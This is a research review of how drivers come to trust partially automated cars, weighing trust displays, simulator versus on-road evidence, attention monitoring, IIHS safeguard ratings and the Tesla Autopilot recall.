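These displays had different effects on trust, although all three seemed to make takeovers better.

| Display | Effect on trust | Effect on takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain face (Beller and colleagues) | Higher | More time left before a collision |
| Seven bars (Helldin and colleagues) | Lower | Faster |
| Heartbeat (Kunze and colleagues) | Fell as the fog thickened | Larger safety margin, no significant change in speed |

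Lower trust is an improvement if drivers had been trusting the car more than its abilities justified. A manufacturer that judged the seven-bar display by customer satisfaction might reject it for lowering trust, even though that effect made it useful.

The drivers who saw the uncertain face may have been right to trust the car more, because a car that signals when it is having difficulty deserves more trust than one that fails without warning.

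Average trust therefore cannot show whether a display works. A working display should make trust rise and fall with the car's ability. The heartbeat experiment comes closest to showing this, but the researchers assumed that the car was less able in fog and did not measure how often it failed there. The car failed only once, at the same point for everyone, so the experiment cannot show whether drivers trusted it the right amount at each level of visibility.

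### Do explanations help?

An explanation may help a driver predict what the car will do next. If the car slows and a voice says "roadworks ahead", the driver learns that the car has detected the roadworks. Koo and colleagues (2015) compared explaining *why* a car acts with explaining *how* it acts. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) lists that study among those where more transparency improved performance.

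Taylor's team tested spoken explanations with 30 drivers in a simulated car with conditional automation. One voice assistant described the upcoming event and the reason for it together. The other described the event and gave the reason only if the driver asked. The information was always accurate for some drivers and accurate only 67% of the time for others.

Drivers found the assistant that waited for a question more natural. They took over faster with either assistant when its information was always accurate. When the assistant that waited was always accurate, they also complied with more takeover requests.

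The drivers had apparently learned to discount an unreliable voice, which is a form of calibration. But this can be dangerous if the same voice also issues takeover requests. A driver who has heard two false reports of roadworks may hesitate when they really do need to take over.

Explanations can also make an unreliable system more persuasive. Taylor and colleagues describe a 1996 target-recognition experiment by Entin and Entin in which more transparency led to the best performance when the automated assistant was reliable and the worst when it was unreliable.

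Explanations also take time. In the earlier example at 74 mph, a driver who first listened to a three-second explanation would have only 1.9 of the 4.9 seconds left to start braking. Explanations are therefore better suited to the minutes before a difficult stretch than to an emergency.

### Confidence scores and missed hazards

The software that detects objects around a car typically gives each detection a confidence score. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the detections are right. If a neural network gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.95, for example, 950 of them should be real objects. If only 850 are, the score is ten percentage points too high, and a display based on it will mislead even a driver who reads it correctly.

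Engineers can check for this error by comparing the scores with recordings in which people have labelled the objects, and adjust the scores to correct it. But the adjustment may not work in conditions that were rare in the recordings, such as an overturned lorry at night, and these are often the conditions where the driver most needs an accurate score.

Even perfect scores would cover only the objects the car has detected. Suppose a car meets 1,000 stopped vehicles and detects 980 of them. For the other 20, it has no score to display, and the screen shows the same empty lane as when the road is clear. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the car had a confidence score of 0 out of 5 just before impact, and displaying that score would have been accurate but would not have helped the driver.

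A display based on driving conditions avoids part of this problem, because a car can measure fog without detecting the van hidden in it. It would not help with hazards that the car misses in clear weather. A display of known limits could warn drivers about some of those. Ford's cars, for example, could have shown the cruise control's limitation with stationary vehicles whenever the driver went faster than 65 mph.

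It is also unclear whether people make good use of confidence information. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose which uninhabited vehicle to use for a task, with advice from automation. They used the advice more accurately when the automation was more transparent, but information about its confidence did not help. The task was not driving, and participants chose between options rather than deciding when to look up. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that showing a confidence percentage on the dashboard would improve drivers' judgement.

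### Pictures of what the car has detected

A display of the surrounding traffic could help a driver notice a hazard the car has missed, such as a van that is on the road but not on the screen, if the driver looks at both. It could also be falsely reassuring, because a driver who has seen the car correctly display hundreds of vehicles may assume that it will display the next one. Even when a vehicle does appear on the screen, the car may not brake for it.

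Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of real commutes every morning and evening for three days. The videos included visualisations of an automated vehicle's uncertainty in detecting pedestrians and vehicles, and in predicting what the pedestrians would do next. Participants rated their trust, perceived safety and mental workload.

Repeating the test over several days is useful because a new display may impress people at first. But people watching a video cannot take over or crash, so their ratings cannot show whether a picture helps drivers rely on the automation at the right times.

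To find out whether a picture simply raises trust, researchers would have to vary the car's ability as well as the display.

| Average trust out of 100 | Car that handles 99% of hazards | Car that handles 90% of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| No picture | 70 | 66 |
| Picture A | 82 | 78 |
| Picture B | 76 | 50 |

Picture A raises trust by 12 points for both cars, so it promotes them without helping people judge which one to rely on. Picture B widens the difference in trust between the two cars from 4 points to 26, as a display should. Testing only the better car would probably make Picture A look more effective.

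### Adapting the message to the driver

An adaptive system would estimate how much the driver trusts the car, compare this with what the car can do, and change its messages accordingly. A driver who trusts the car too much might get an earlier warning, while one who trusts it too little might get more information about what the car has detected.

The car first needs some evidence of the driver's trust, such as gaze. In the heartbeat experiment, one extra glance every ten seconds at the road or instruments was associated with a trust rating about three points lower out of 100. *TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) also used heart rate and facial expressions to predict the trust ratings of 31 people in a simulator. Heart rate may be a poor guide to trust, though, since Kunze and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two.

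The car also needs a model of how trust changes. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, use this equation:

*T*(*k* + 1) = *a* × *T*(*k*) + *b* × *d*(*k*) + *c*

Here *T*(*k*) is the driver's trust at second *k*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term *d*(*k*) is 1 if the car is in roadworks and 0 otherwise. The other three numbers differ from driver to driver: *a* is how much of the current trust carries over to the next second, *b* is the effect of roadworks, and *c* is a steady drift.

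Take an illustrative driver with *a* = 0.98, *b* = −0.010 and *c* = 0.016, whose trust is 0.75 when the car enters roadworks. One second later it is:

0.98 × 0.75 − 0.010 + 0.016 = 0.741

After 30 seconds in the roadworks, the driver's trust would be about 0.55. In the model, drivers use the automation if their trust is above a personal threshold, if they perceive little enough risk, or if their workload is high enough. If this driver's threshold is 0.6 and neither of the other conditions applies, the model predicts that the driver will take over after 21 seconds.

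Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to 16 people in a simulator. For 13 of them, it correctly reproduced, more than 80% of the time, whether the automation was on. It was less accurate at predicting new behaviour. For seven of the people it described well, the researchers fitted the model to only the first half of the drive and tested it on the second half. It was right more than 80% of the time for four of them and less than half the time for two.

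The comparison with the car's ability is the hardest part. The model's threshold predicts when a driver will use the automation, but not whether the driver should. In this experiment the automation could complete the whole route without error, though participants did not know this. If anything, drivers whose trust fell in the roadworks became less well calibrated. A real car would have to estimate its own ability, and its confidence could again be miscalibrated. An overconfident car could lead a rightly sceptical driver to rely on it.

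Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that a car could give drivers with very high trust more time to take over. This is sensible because an unnecessarily early warning usually does little harm. But they only modelled the drivers' behaviour and did not test whether changing the warning would improve it.

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, estimates a range for each driver's trust instead of a single value. In a simulator study with 20 people, this method predicted drivers' use of the automation up to a minute ahead better than two alternatives did. It still depends partly on asking drivers how much they trust the car, and owners may not tolerate being asked often. Of the earlier estimators the paper reviews, only one was tested on the road, and it estimated workload rather than trust (Caber and colleagues, 2024).

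### Assistants that can hold a conversation

A conversational assistant could adapt its explanation to the driver's questions. It could also make trust less specific, because the same voice may recommend a restaurant, explain a lane change and ask the driver to take over. Feng suggests that good advice on one subject might increase a driver's reliance on the assistant for another, but treats this as an open question. Researchers could test it by varying the quality of the advice and the quality of the system's driving separately.

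There is little evidence that conversation helps drivers take over. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy people felt and how engaged they appeared, but the reported analysis did not establish whether they took over better. A driver who is awake can still be paying attention to the conversation instead of the road.

An assistant that composes its own sentences can also change what the driver thinks is allowed. "Please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" imply different duties, and a small change in wording could turn a cautious message into permission. Researchers would need to test the range of things an assistant might say, not just one approved script.

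Feng also points out that a friendly conversation after a driving error could restore a driver's trust before the car's driving has improved. A related problem arises if an assistant has learned from earlier trips that a driver needs little warning at roadworks, and an update then changes how the car handles them. Both the driver and the assistant may then be relying on experience with the old version.

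## How far can driving simulator results on trust be believed?

Most of the experiments on displays and takeovers, and many of those on instruction, took place in driving simulators. The few comparisons with real driving suggest that simulators can show the direction of an effect correctly but are poor at showing its size. This matters a lot for research on trust, because the claim that drivers trust a car *too much* depends on how much they trust it.

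### Absolute and relative validity

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as the road. It has relative validity if it gives the same direction and order of effects. Suppose drivers on the road respond to a chime in 2 seconds and to a warning light in 3. A simulator where they take 2 and 3 seconds has absolute validity. If they take 3 and 4.5 seconds, it has only relative validity, and if they take 4 and 3.5 seconds, it has neither.

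A simulator could rank five displays correctly by how much drivers trust them, even if everyone's trust was 20 points higher than it would be on the road. This relative validity is enough for a manufacturer choosing between a chime and a light. An engineer setting a time budget for drivers to take over needs absolute validity, meaning that the simulator's values match those on the road, and so does anyone who wants to know whether drivers over-trust a system.

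Trust is harder to study in a simulator than reaction time, because two common definitions of trust, Lee and See's and Mayer and Davis's, involve vulnerability. Participants can believe that the software steers well, and might believe the same of a real car. But they can't show that they would risk their lives on it, because in a simulator they risk little more than embarrassment. A trust questionnaire given in a simulator may therefore measure participants' beliefs about reliability and their guesses about how they would feel on a real road.

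### Four reasons a simulator can mislead

A driver who fails to notice a stopped lorry in a simulator won't be hurt, which may be why Vasta and Biondi found a larger increase in secondary tasks in simulators than on real roads.

Simulator sessions are also short, so they mostly measure first impressions. Bhalla and colleagues gave each participant two drives of 11 to 12 minutes. In Beggiato's road study, new users' trust took about three and a half hours of driving to settle, roughly nine times as long as both drives together.

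Events happen far more often in simulators than on the road. The first drive in Bhalla's study had eight, or about one every 90 seconds, including a broken-down truck, an animal crossing the road and an ambulance. The car was supposed to handle these events, and none was a failure, but experiments on takeovers have to include failures or requests for the driver to take over. If a simulated car fails once every 10 minutes and a real one fails once every 5,000 miles, or 5,000 minutes at 60 mph, the simulated car fails 500 times as often.

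| Chance of a failure | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| During a six-second look away | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 |
| During the next half-hour | 95% | 0.6% |

A sensible person would watch the simulated car much more closely than the real one, because a failure is 500 times as likely during each look away. The same person might rate their trust in the simulated car at 50 out of 100 and in the real car at 95, and be well calibrated both times.

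Finally, volunteers expect something to happen. In *Trust in an Autonomously driven Simulator and Vehicle Performing Maneuvers*, Morgan, Williams and colleagues (2018) write that participants in an earlier simulator study probably learned to expect takeover requests, even though the requests were unpredictable, and were ready to take over.

These problems push the results in different directions. The lack of danger should make people more relaxed, while frequent failures and the expectation of an event should make them more alert. Researchers therefore can't correct a simulator result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

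### Taking control of a simulator and a Tesla

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on British motorways with Autopilot on. Every 30 to 45 seconds, drivers in both settings received a non-urgent request, on a screen and by recorded voice, to hand over or resume control.

Drivers took a median of 4.56 seconds to resume control in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. The slowest response took 25.8 seconds in the simulator and 15.4 seconds on the road. The researchers accept that the simulator lacked absolute validity.

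The danger of real traffic may have made the Tesla drivers take control faster, but so may differences in the controls and in the drivers' experience. The Tesla drivers could take control by braking or steering, whereas the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen. The Tesla drivers had also used driver assistance before and had taken extra training for insurance purposes, while the simulator drivers had never used such systems. Eriksson and colleagues think the setting explains most of the difference, because earlier studies of other in-car tasks found differences of a similar size.

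Their evidence for relative validity is weaker than it looks. They report a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times, but they sorted both lists from fastest to slowest before calculating it. Almost any two sorted lists correlate strongly. For example, shoe sizes of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 have a correlation of 0.98 with bus waits of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 12 minutes. The result suggests that the two sets had a similar spread, with a few very slow responses in each. It can't show that a driver who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road, because different people took part in each.

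A more direct test of relative validity compares the order of the two transition times, which differed between the simulator and the road. In the simulator, drivers took longer to resume control than to hand it over (4.56 against 4.20 seconds), but on the road they were slightly quicker to resume it (3.08 against 3.18 seconds). The road difference is small enough to be chance, so this isn't strong evidence against relative validity either.

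### The same people in a simulator and a real automated car

Morgan's team had the same people ride through T-junctions in a simulator and in an automated Land Rover on a university campus. The same decision-making software controlled both. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each turn. The researchers had expected higher trust in the simulator because it did not move, but the averages were almost the same: 7.86 in the simulator and 7.76 in the car.

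There was also some sign of relative validity. In both settings, people generally trusted the vehicle more on turns where it gave way to other traffic than on turns with no traffic, which the researchers had not predicted.

This is encouraging, but the real car was not very dangerous. It never went faster than 20 mph, a safety driver could take over, marshals stood around the route, and participants could order an emergency stop. The ratings may have matched because neither ride felt risky. The comparison also leaves out some people who felt sick in the simulator, where 24% of participants had dropped out after three circuits.

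Participants in the study by Morgan and colleagues never had to take over, so it compared what they said about their trust but not how they relied on the vehicle. The title of a more recent simulator study, *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025), indicates that the two can differ. Similar trust ratings in a simulator and on the road therefore do not guarantee similar behaviour.

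### Were drivers more careful on Dutch roads?

In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) studied 30 people driving a Toyota Corolla near Delft and Rotterdam. They had no simulator group, so they could only compare their results with earlier research. They concluded that driving support harms people's attitudes to safety less than some simulator studies suggest.

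The drivers said they would watch the road as much as in manual driving or slightly more, and would not do more secondary tasks. When using adaptive cruise control, they kept a foot on or above the pedals 65.8% of the time. They rated their trust in the automation aloud every 40 seconds, and the average was about 75%.

This caution may have had more to do with the car than with the road. The steering support could not keep the car in its lane without the driver's help, and it conflicted with the driver's steering about three times a minute, so drivers could hardly forget that they had to steer. A hands-free system on the same roads might have produced quite different attitudes. An experimenter also sat in the back, and the drive lasted only about an hour.

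The study gives stronger evidence that research methods can fail outside the simulator. Drivers were supposed to press a small sensor under one thumb whenever they felt at risk. The team had used the device successfully in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, a simulator study of 25 people. On the road, 15 of the 30 drivers sometimes forgot to press it, 15 sometimes pressed it late, and only eight had no difficulty. They may have been too busy driving to use the sensor reliably.

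Detecting risk from drivers' physiological signals was also difficult. Stapel and colleagues found that skin conductance rose on average across many risky moments, but a neural network given skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size could not reliably identify individual ones. Such signals are easier to find in a simulator, where everyone can face the same hazard under the same lighting.

The study cannot show how trust and perceived risk are related on the road, because the paper reports the correlation as positive in one place and negative in another.

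### Do simpler simulators give different results?

Simulators range from a desk with a gaming wheel to a real car body on a moving platform. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 papers to see whether such differences affect the results. It collected 150 average takeover times and used a computer program to sort them into four groups with similar experimental conditions.

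| Most common type of simulator | No secondary task | Takeover request given | Average takeover time | Average crash rate (number of values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity (60% of group) | 6% | 98% | 2.54 s | 15.4% (10) |
| High-fidelity (89%) | 32% | 79% | 2.64 s | 1.7% (8) |
| Low-fidelity (60%) | 53% | 27% | 1.55 s | 0% (4) |
| Medium-fidelity (90%) | 29% | 100% | 3.18 s | No data |

The group with mostly low-fidelity simulators had the shortest takeover times and no crashes. But its drivers were less likely to be doing another task, so they may have been quick because they were watching the road. The crash figure is based on only four values.

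The two high-fidelity groups had very different crash rates, so the quality of the simulator can't be the main explanation for crashes. Soares and colleagues also based the groups partly on journal rankings. The review shows that the design of an experiment can change its results a lot, but it can't show which kind of simulator is closest to real driving, because it included no road studies.

Simple set-ups are still in use. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles*, which received ethics approval in 2025, tested 13 people on a simulator with three screens and a gaming wheel.

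### Test tracks, hidden drivers and owners' cars

On a test track, as in the Volvo experiments, the car really moves and the driver can hit a real object. But a track has little or no ordinary traffic, and participants may still feel protected by the organisers.

Researchers can also use the "Wizard of Oz" method, which the Volvo tests partly relied on. The participant sits at the wheel and believes the car is driving itself, while a hidden driver uses a second set of controls. This lets researchers study systems that do not exist yet, including in real traffic, and choose when the "automation" makes a mistake. However, it measures trust in a person's driving, which may be smoother or less consistent than a computer's. The hidden driver also has to prevent any real crash, so researchers cannot study the most dangerous failures. If participants guess that a person is driving, they may trust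 the car for that reason.

Some studies fake only part of the system. In Eriksson's road test, Autopilot drove the car, but an experimenter in the back seat triggered the requests to switch control.

Cameras and sensors in owners' cars record drivers who face real risks and have months of experience, but researchers can't control what happens and seldom know how much the driver trusted the car at the time. They also have to wait a long time for rare failures. The cars in Fridman's study covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. If a system failed silently once every 10,000 miles, there would be about 11 failures over that distance. A simulator team could show the same failure to 11 people in a few days.

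Using a production car also limits what researchers can test. Stapel's team wanted to see how trust changed when drivers went along with the car's steering as much as they safely could. They had to drop this test because the car is designed to steer less well when it detects that the driver has become passive.

### Which simulator findings to believe

A simulator finding is more likely to hold on the road if it concerns the direction of an effect and doesn't depend on fear of injury or on how often the car fails.

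| Simulator finding | Does it hold on the road? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers look away more with partial automation on | Probably | The effect did not differ significantly between simulator and road studies in Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis |
| People trust some low-speed manoeuvres more than others | Perhaps | Morgan and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in a real car |
| Drivers take a certain number of seconds to take over | Not as an exact figure | Drivers in Eriksson's simulator took about 1.5 seconds longer than those on the road |
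| Automation greatly increases secondary tasks | Not by the same amount | Vasta and Biondi found a much smaller increase on the road |
| A certain percentage of drivers crash | No | Average rates ranged from 0% to 15% even among groups of simulator experiments |
| Higher trust makes drivers miss more silent failures | Untested | Neither Eriksson nor Morgan included silent failures |
| A display or lesson keeps trust calibrated for months | Untested | Neither comparison followed people for months |

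The uncertainty display from the heartbeat experiment, for example, would plausibly also make drivers more careful in fog on a real road. But a manufacturer should not rely on the figure of 1.2 extra seconds before a collision, and owners might stop looking at the heartbeat after a few months without a failure. The manufacturer could check whether the display makes drivers more careful by testing the car with and without it on a track, but would need to follow owners for months to check whether they still looked at it.

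## Does driver monitoring correct over-trust or only enforce attention?

Driver monitoring is meant to change how drivers behave, while lessons and displays are meant to change what they believe about their cars. A monitoring system checks whether drivers are watching the road or holding the wheel and warns them if they aren't. Drivers respond to these alerts, but there is little evidence that the alerts change what they think the car can handle. Some drivers may even come to rely on the alerts to tell them when to look up.

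### From the first alert to the lockout

The Autopilot version in the month-long Tesla study used only a torque sensor, which measures the turning force on the steering wheel. According to IIHS, drivers could clear the first reminder with a small steering movement or by using certain other controls. Other cars have touch sensors in the rim of the wheel, which detect even a still hand.

Many newer systems also use a camera. The software finds the driver's eyes, nose and mouth in each image and estimates from their positions which way the head is turned. If the pupils are clearly visible, it also estimates where the eyes are pointing. It then matches that direction to part of the cabin, such as the windscreen or the central screen, and starts a timer when the driver looks at a part that doesn't count as looking at the road.

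If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts escalate. When an IIHS test driver looked away from the road and held a foam block in both hands, the Teammate system in a Lexus LS gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds. After 16 seconds, it began an emergency slowdown.

The rule for resetting the timer also affects which drivers get a warning. If a driver repeatedly looks away for four seconds and then glances at the road for half a second, a five-second timer that restarts with every glance will never go off, even though the driver is looking away 89% of the time. A rule that allowed ten seconds of looking away in any 30 would catch the same driver after 11 seconds. The San Antonio BlueCruise driver's system had a timer that restarted with each brief glance at the road.

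Every sensor passes some inattentive drivers and warns some attentive ones.

| Sensor | Inattentive driver it may pass | Attentive driver it may warn |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Holds the wheel while reading a message | Watches the road with a hand resting still on the wheel |
| Touch | Holds the wheel while reading a message | Watches the road with hands just off the wheel |
| Camera, head direction | Faces forward with eyes lowered | Turns to check a blind spot |
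| Camera, gaze direction | Looks at the road while thinking about work | Watches the road with eyes hidden by glare |

None of these sensors can detect what the driver expects the car to do. A driver who looks straight ahead with both hands on the wheel, sure that the car will brake for a stopped van, would pass all their checks. Some drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments were in this situation and hit the object in front of them.

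### What might drivers learn from an alert?

Drivers might learn from an alert that the system needs their supervision. The alert might instead make them look up without changing how much they trust the system, much as a speed camera slows down people who think the limit is too low. Or they might start looking away until the alert sounds.

| If alerts... | First reminders over several weeks | With the alerts switched off | When the car silently misses a hazard |
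|---|---|---|---|
| teach drivers that the system needs them | Become rarer | Drivers keep watching | Drivers are ready to act |
| change behaviour but not belief | Could rise or fall | Drivers look away more | Drivers may see the hazard but act late |
| become a cue to look up | Stay common or increase | Drivers wait for a warning that never comes | Drivers see it only if they look up in time |

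The Tesla study fits poorly with the idea that alerts teach drivers to supervise. Over the month, first reminders became more common and escalations rarer. Drivers were learning to answer the reminders quickly, within about three seconds on average, but not to avoid triggering them. Even losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip did not reliably change behaviour, since one driver was locked out repeatedly.

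Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, says escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but better safeguards are needed to turn this change into more attentive driving. The study did not establish what the drivers believed. Because the reminders were about their hands, some drivers may have decided that holding the wheel was pointless while still accepting that they had to watch the road. But drivers also looked away more around the time of the reminders as the month went on.

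The Volvo field trial is a weaker test. The second software update changed the car's attention reminders, but the new reminders did not prevent distraction among the nine drivers who had them. These drivers were also recruited and trained differently from the others, so the trial cannot show whether the new reminders helped.

The best evidence that alerts can change behaviour without changing belief comes from Volvo's test track. Alerts kept drivers' eyes on the road, but nearly all of those who crashed had expected the automation to act. The drivers used the system for only half an hour, though, and months of alerts might change what drivers expect.

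The camera in Super Cruise may likewise help explain why its drivers watched the road more than owners' stated beliefs would suggest. But some owners may have felt comfortable looking away because they expected the camera system to alert them, in which case they were relying on the monitor.

Relying on the monitor is risky because an attention alert depends on how long the driver has looked away, not on what is happening on the road. In a hypothetical example, a driver looks away until warned, watches the road for two seconds and looks away again. Hazards come into view at random moments, five seconds before a collision, and the driver must look up at least 2.5 seconds before impact to avoid the collision.

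| Time until the alert | Share of time spent looking away | Hazards seen too late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 50% | 0% |
| 3 s | 60% | 10% |
| 5 s | 71% | 36% |
| 10 s | 83% | 63% |

If a driver answers every alert immediately, the alerts never escalate. A short time limit would make such a driver much safer, even if the driver learned nothing about the car from it.

Overall, the evidence that monitoring enforces attention is stronger than the evidence that it corrects over-trust, and it is unclear how many drivers use the alerts as a cue. In DeGuzman's simulator study, every driver had an attention monitor, and instruction still produced some improvement. A more direct test would be to switch off the alerts for half of a group of experienced owners on a test track, then compare how the two halves respond to a silent failure.

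### How IIHS rated 14 systems

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024) rates the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. Only Lexus Teammate was rated acceptable overall. General Motors' Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were marginal, and the other 11 systems were poor.

| Category | Main requirements for a good rating | Systems rated good, out of 14 |
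|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects when the driver's eyes are off the road or their hands aren't ready to steer | 0 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert, such as sound and a visual warning, within 10 s; a third kind or a slowdown before 20 s | 4 |
| Emergency procedures | Slowdown begins within 35 s, the car calls for help, and the driver can't restart the automation on that drive | 1 |
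| Lane changes | Driver starts or confirms each one | 12 |
| Restarting after a stop | Only if the driver is watching the road and the stop lasted no more than two minutes | 7 |
| Shared steering | Lane centring stays on when the driver steers within the lane | 11 |
| Safety features | Automation needs a fastened seat belt, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention | 3 |

The time limits are fairly generous. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35. Even so, seven of the systems did not give two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds. Three took no emergency action when the driver kept ignoring warnings.

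Some systems also switched themselves off without warning. Volvo's Pilot Assist did this if the driver unfastened the seat belt. The shutoff was meant to prevent misuse, but it could cause mode confusion by leaving the driver thinking that the car was still steering.

The two Ford systems had the best driver-monitoring scores in IIHS's table. Both were rated acceptable in that category and good for attention reminders. One was BlueCruise in the Mustang Mach-E. That model was involved in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, where the monitoring classed both drivers as attentive. The ratings still help identify weak safeguards, such as a system that ignores a driver who looks away for 15 seconds. But IIHS engineers tested long, deliberate lapses, so a system that passes may still miss the brief, repeated glances of someone reading a map.

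The ratings also don't show whether owners trust a car appropriately, because the engineers tested how the car responded to a disengaged driver. The Tesla software they tested predated the December 2023 recall, and other manufacturers have probably changed theirs too. IIHS president David Harkey expected rapid improvements, some through simple software updates. The institute's table still listed only the same 14 systems in January 2026, and the news IIHS (2026) published between May and September included no new round of ratings.

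### Letting the driver steer too

Another way to keep drivers involved is to let them steer without switching off the automation, as Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist do. In the versions IIHS studied, drivers who steered switched off Autopilot's steering and had to turn it back on themselves. Super Cruise could resume by itself, but only once the driver had returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes with a delay.

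IIHS surveyed 1,260 regular users of these four systems online. Each watched videos from the driver's viewpoint in a car of their own brand, with the automation on. The road was clear in one video, and in the others the car overtook a pickup with a trailer, which either stayed on the edge of its lane or had been weaving in and out of it. Participants said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

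| Situation | Users of shared-steering systems, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side; similar answers about their hands |
| Pickup on the lane line | 26% more likely to steer; 40% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel |
| Pickup that had been weaving | 29% more likely to steer; 48% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel |

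These are relative differences, so "40% less likely" could mean 30% of drivers instead of 50%, or 3% instead of 5%. Each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so hands-free driving alone is less likely to explain the results. But owners chose their own cars, and people who like to steer may prefer certain brands.

The survey measured only what people said they would do. Someone watching a video knows that something is about to happen and has nothing else to do. After an hour on the motorway, the same person might not notice the pickup or might take the wheel too late.

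If shared steering does make drivers readier to intervene, the effect doesn't seem to depend on their understanding the system, since owners were often wrong about whether theirs kept helping when they steered. Mueller suggests that people become less willing to intervene if they repeatedly have to switch the system back on. Shared steering could therefore, like an attention alert, make drivers readier to act without correcting their beliefs about the system.

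### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers who tried to steer, which it said could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Its main concern was that the monitoring was too weak for what the system could do. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 109 crashes in which investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. In a partly overlapping set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

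These drivers had met Tesla's monitoring requirements, so a driver could meet them without being ready to act. As with other crash files, the figures do not show how often this happened.

The agency also described 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. Of these crashes, 43 happened less than five seconds later. Some of these drivers may have trusted a function that was no longer working, and a reminder tied to that function would not have helped.

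In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all of its cars in the US, to change their software. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) accepts that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but says Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Depending on the car's hardware, the changes included more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on and off, and extra checks when drivers used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and signs.

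Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could also lose access to Autopilot for a time, after three or five forced disengagements, according to IoT World Today. A suspension is a stronger penalty than losing the system for one trip, and might do more to change behaviour, but the driver still doesn't learn from it which hazards the car misses.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, received the update. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the update worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. It also says that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

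Nine of the 20 cars hit something in their path, six lost traction, and in five the driver seemed to have cancelled the steering by accident. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. This is evidence against an improvement when the camera is covered, but it doesn't show whether the update helped with drivers the camera can see.

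The crash count is weak evidence about whether the recall worked. NHTSA had identified 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. There were 20 in the four and a half months after the recall, or four or five a month. But the later count was preliminary, and cars received the update at different times, so the drop is not good evidence that the recall worked. The 20 crashes don't prove that it failed either, since even an update that prevented most crashes would leave some.

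After the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the stricter attention checks and the period over which they assessed the driver, and issued other updates that it did not include in the recall. NHTSA asked how many miles owners had driven since the recall update and how many warnings and suspensions they had received. These figures would help show the update's effect, but NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that the company requested confidentiality for its entire first reply, so no public version is available.

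Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of trying to get away with the smallest possible remedy, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. NHTSA's early findings give this criticism some support, but a better test would compare how often the same drivers looked away before and after the update.

### Sleeping drivers and the rules on monitoring

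The safeguards were still in dispute in September 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to the US transportation secretary about an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards in conditions where the camera cannot see the driver properly, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Tesla says its systems require a "fully attentive" driver.

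The videos are better evidence about the monitoring than about the drivers. If a driver really slept for several minutes while the automation stayed on, the car failed to enforce even the most basic form of attention. The videos cannot show how common sleeping is, because people are more likely to film and share a sleeping driver than an attentive one, and some of the drivers may have been pretending. They also do not show that the drivers over-trusted the car, since people fall asleep while steering by hand too.

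European approval rules include UN Regulation 171, which requires cars with driver assistance systems of this kind to check whether the driver is engaged and to escalate warnings if not. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, grades assisted driving on both driver engagement and how much help the system gives. This is closer to assessing calibration than a test of monitoring alone, because a more capable system may need to do more to keep its driver involved. But neither the regulation nor the grade measures what owners believe about their systems.

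In the US, ratings have put some pressure on manufacturers. According to IIHS, Consumer Reports announced that it would award points for partial automation only to cars with adequate driver monitoring. Motor1 reports that IIHS plans to add impairment detection to the criteria for its highest safety award.

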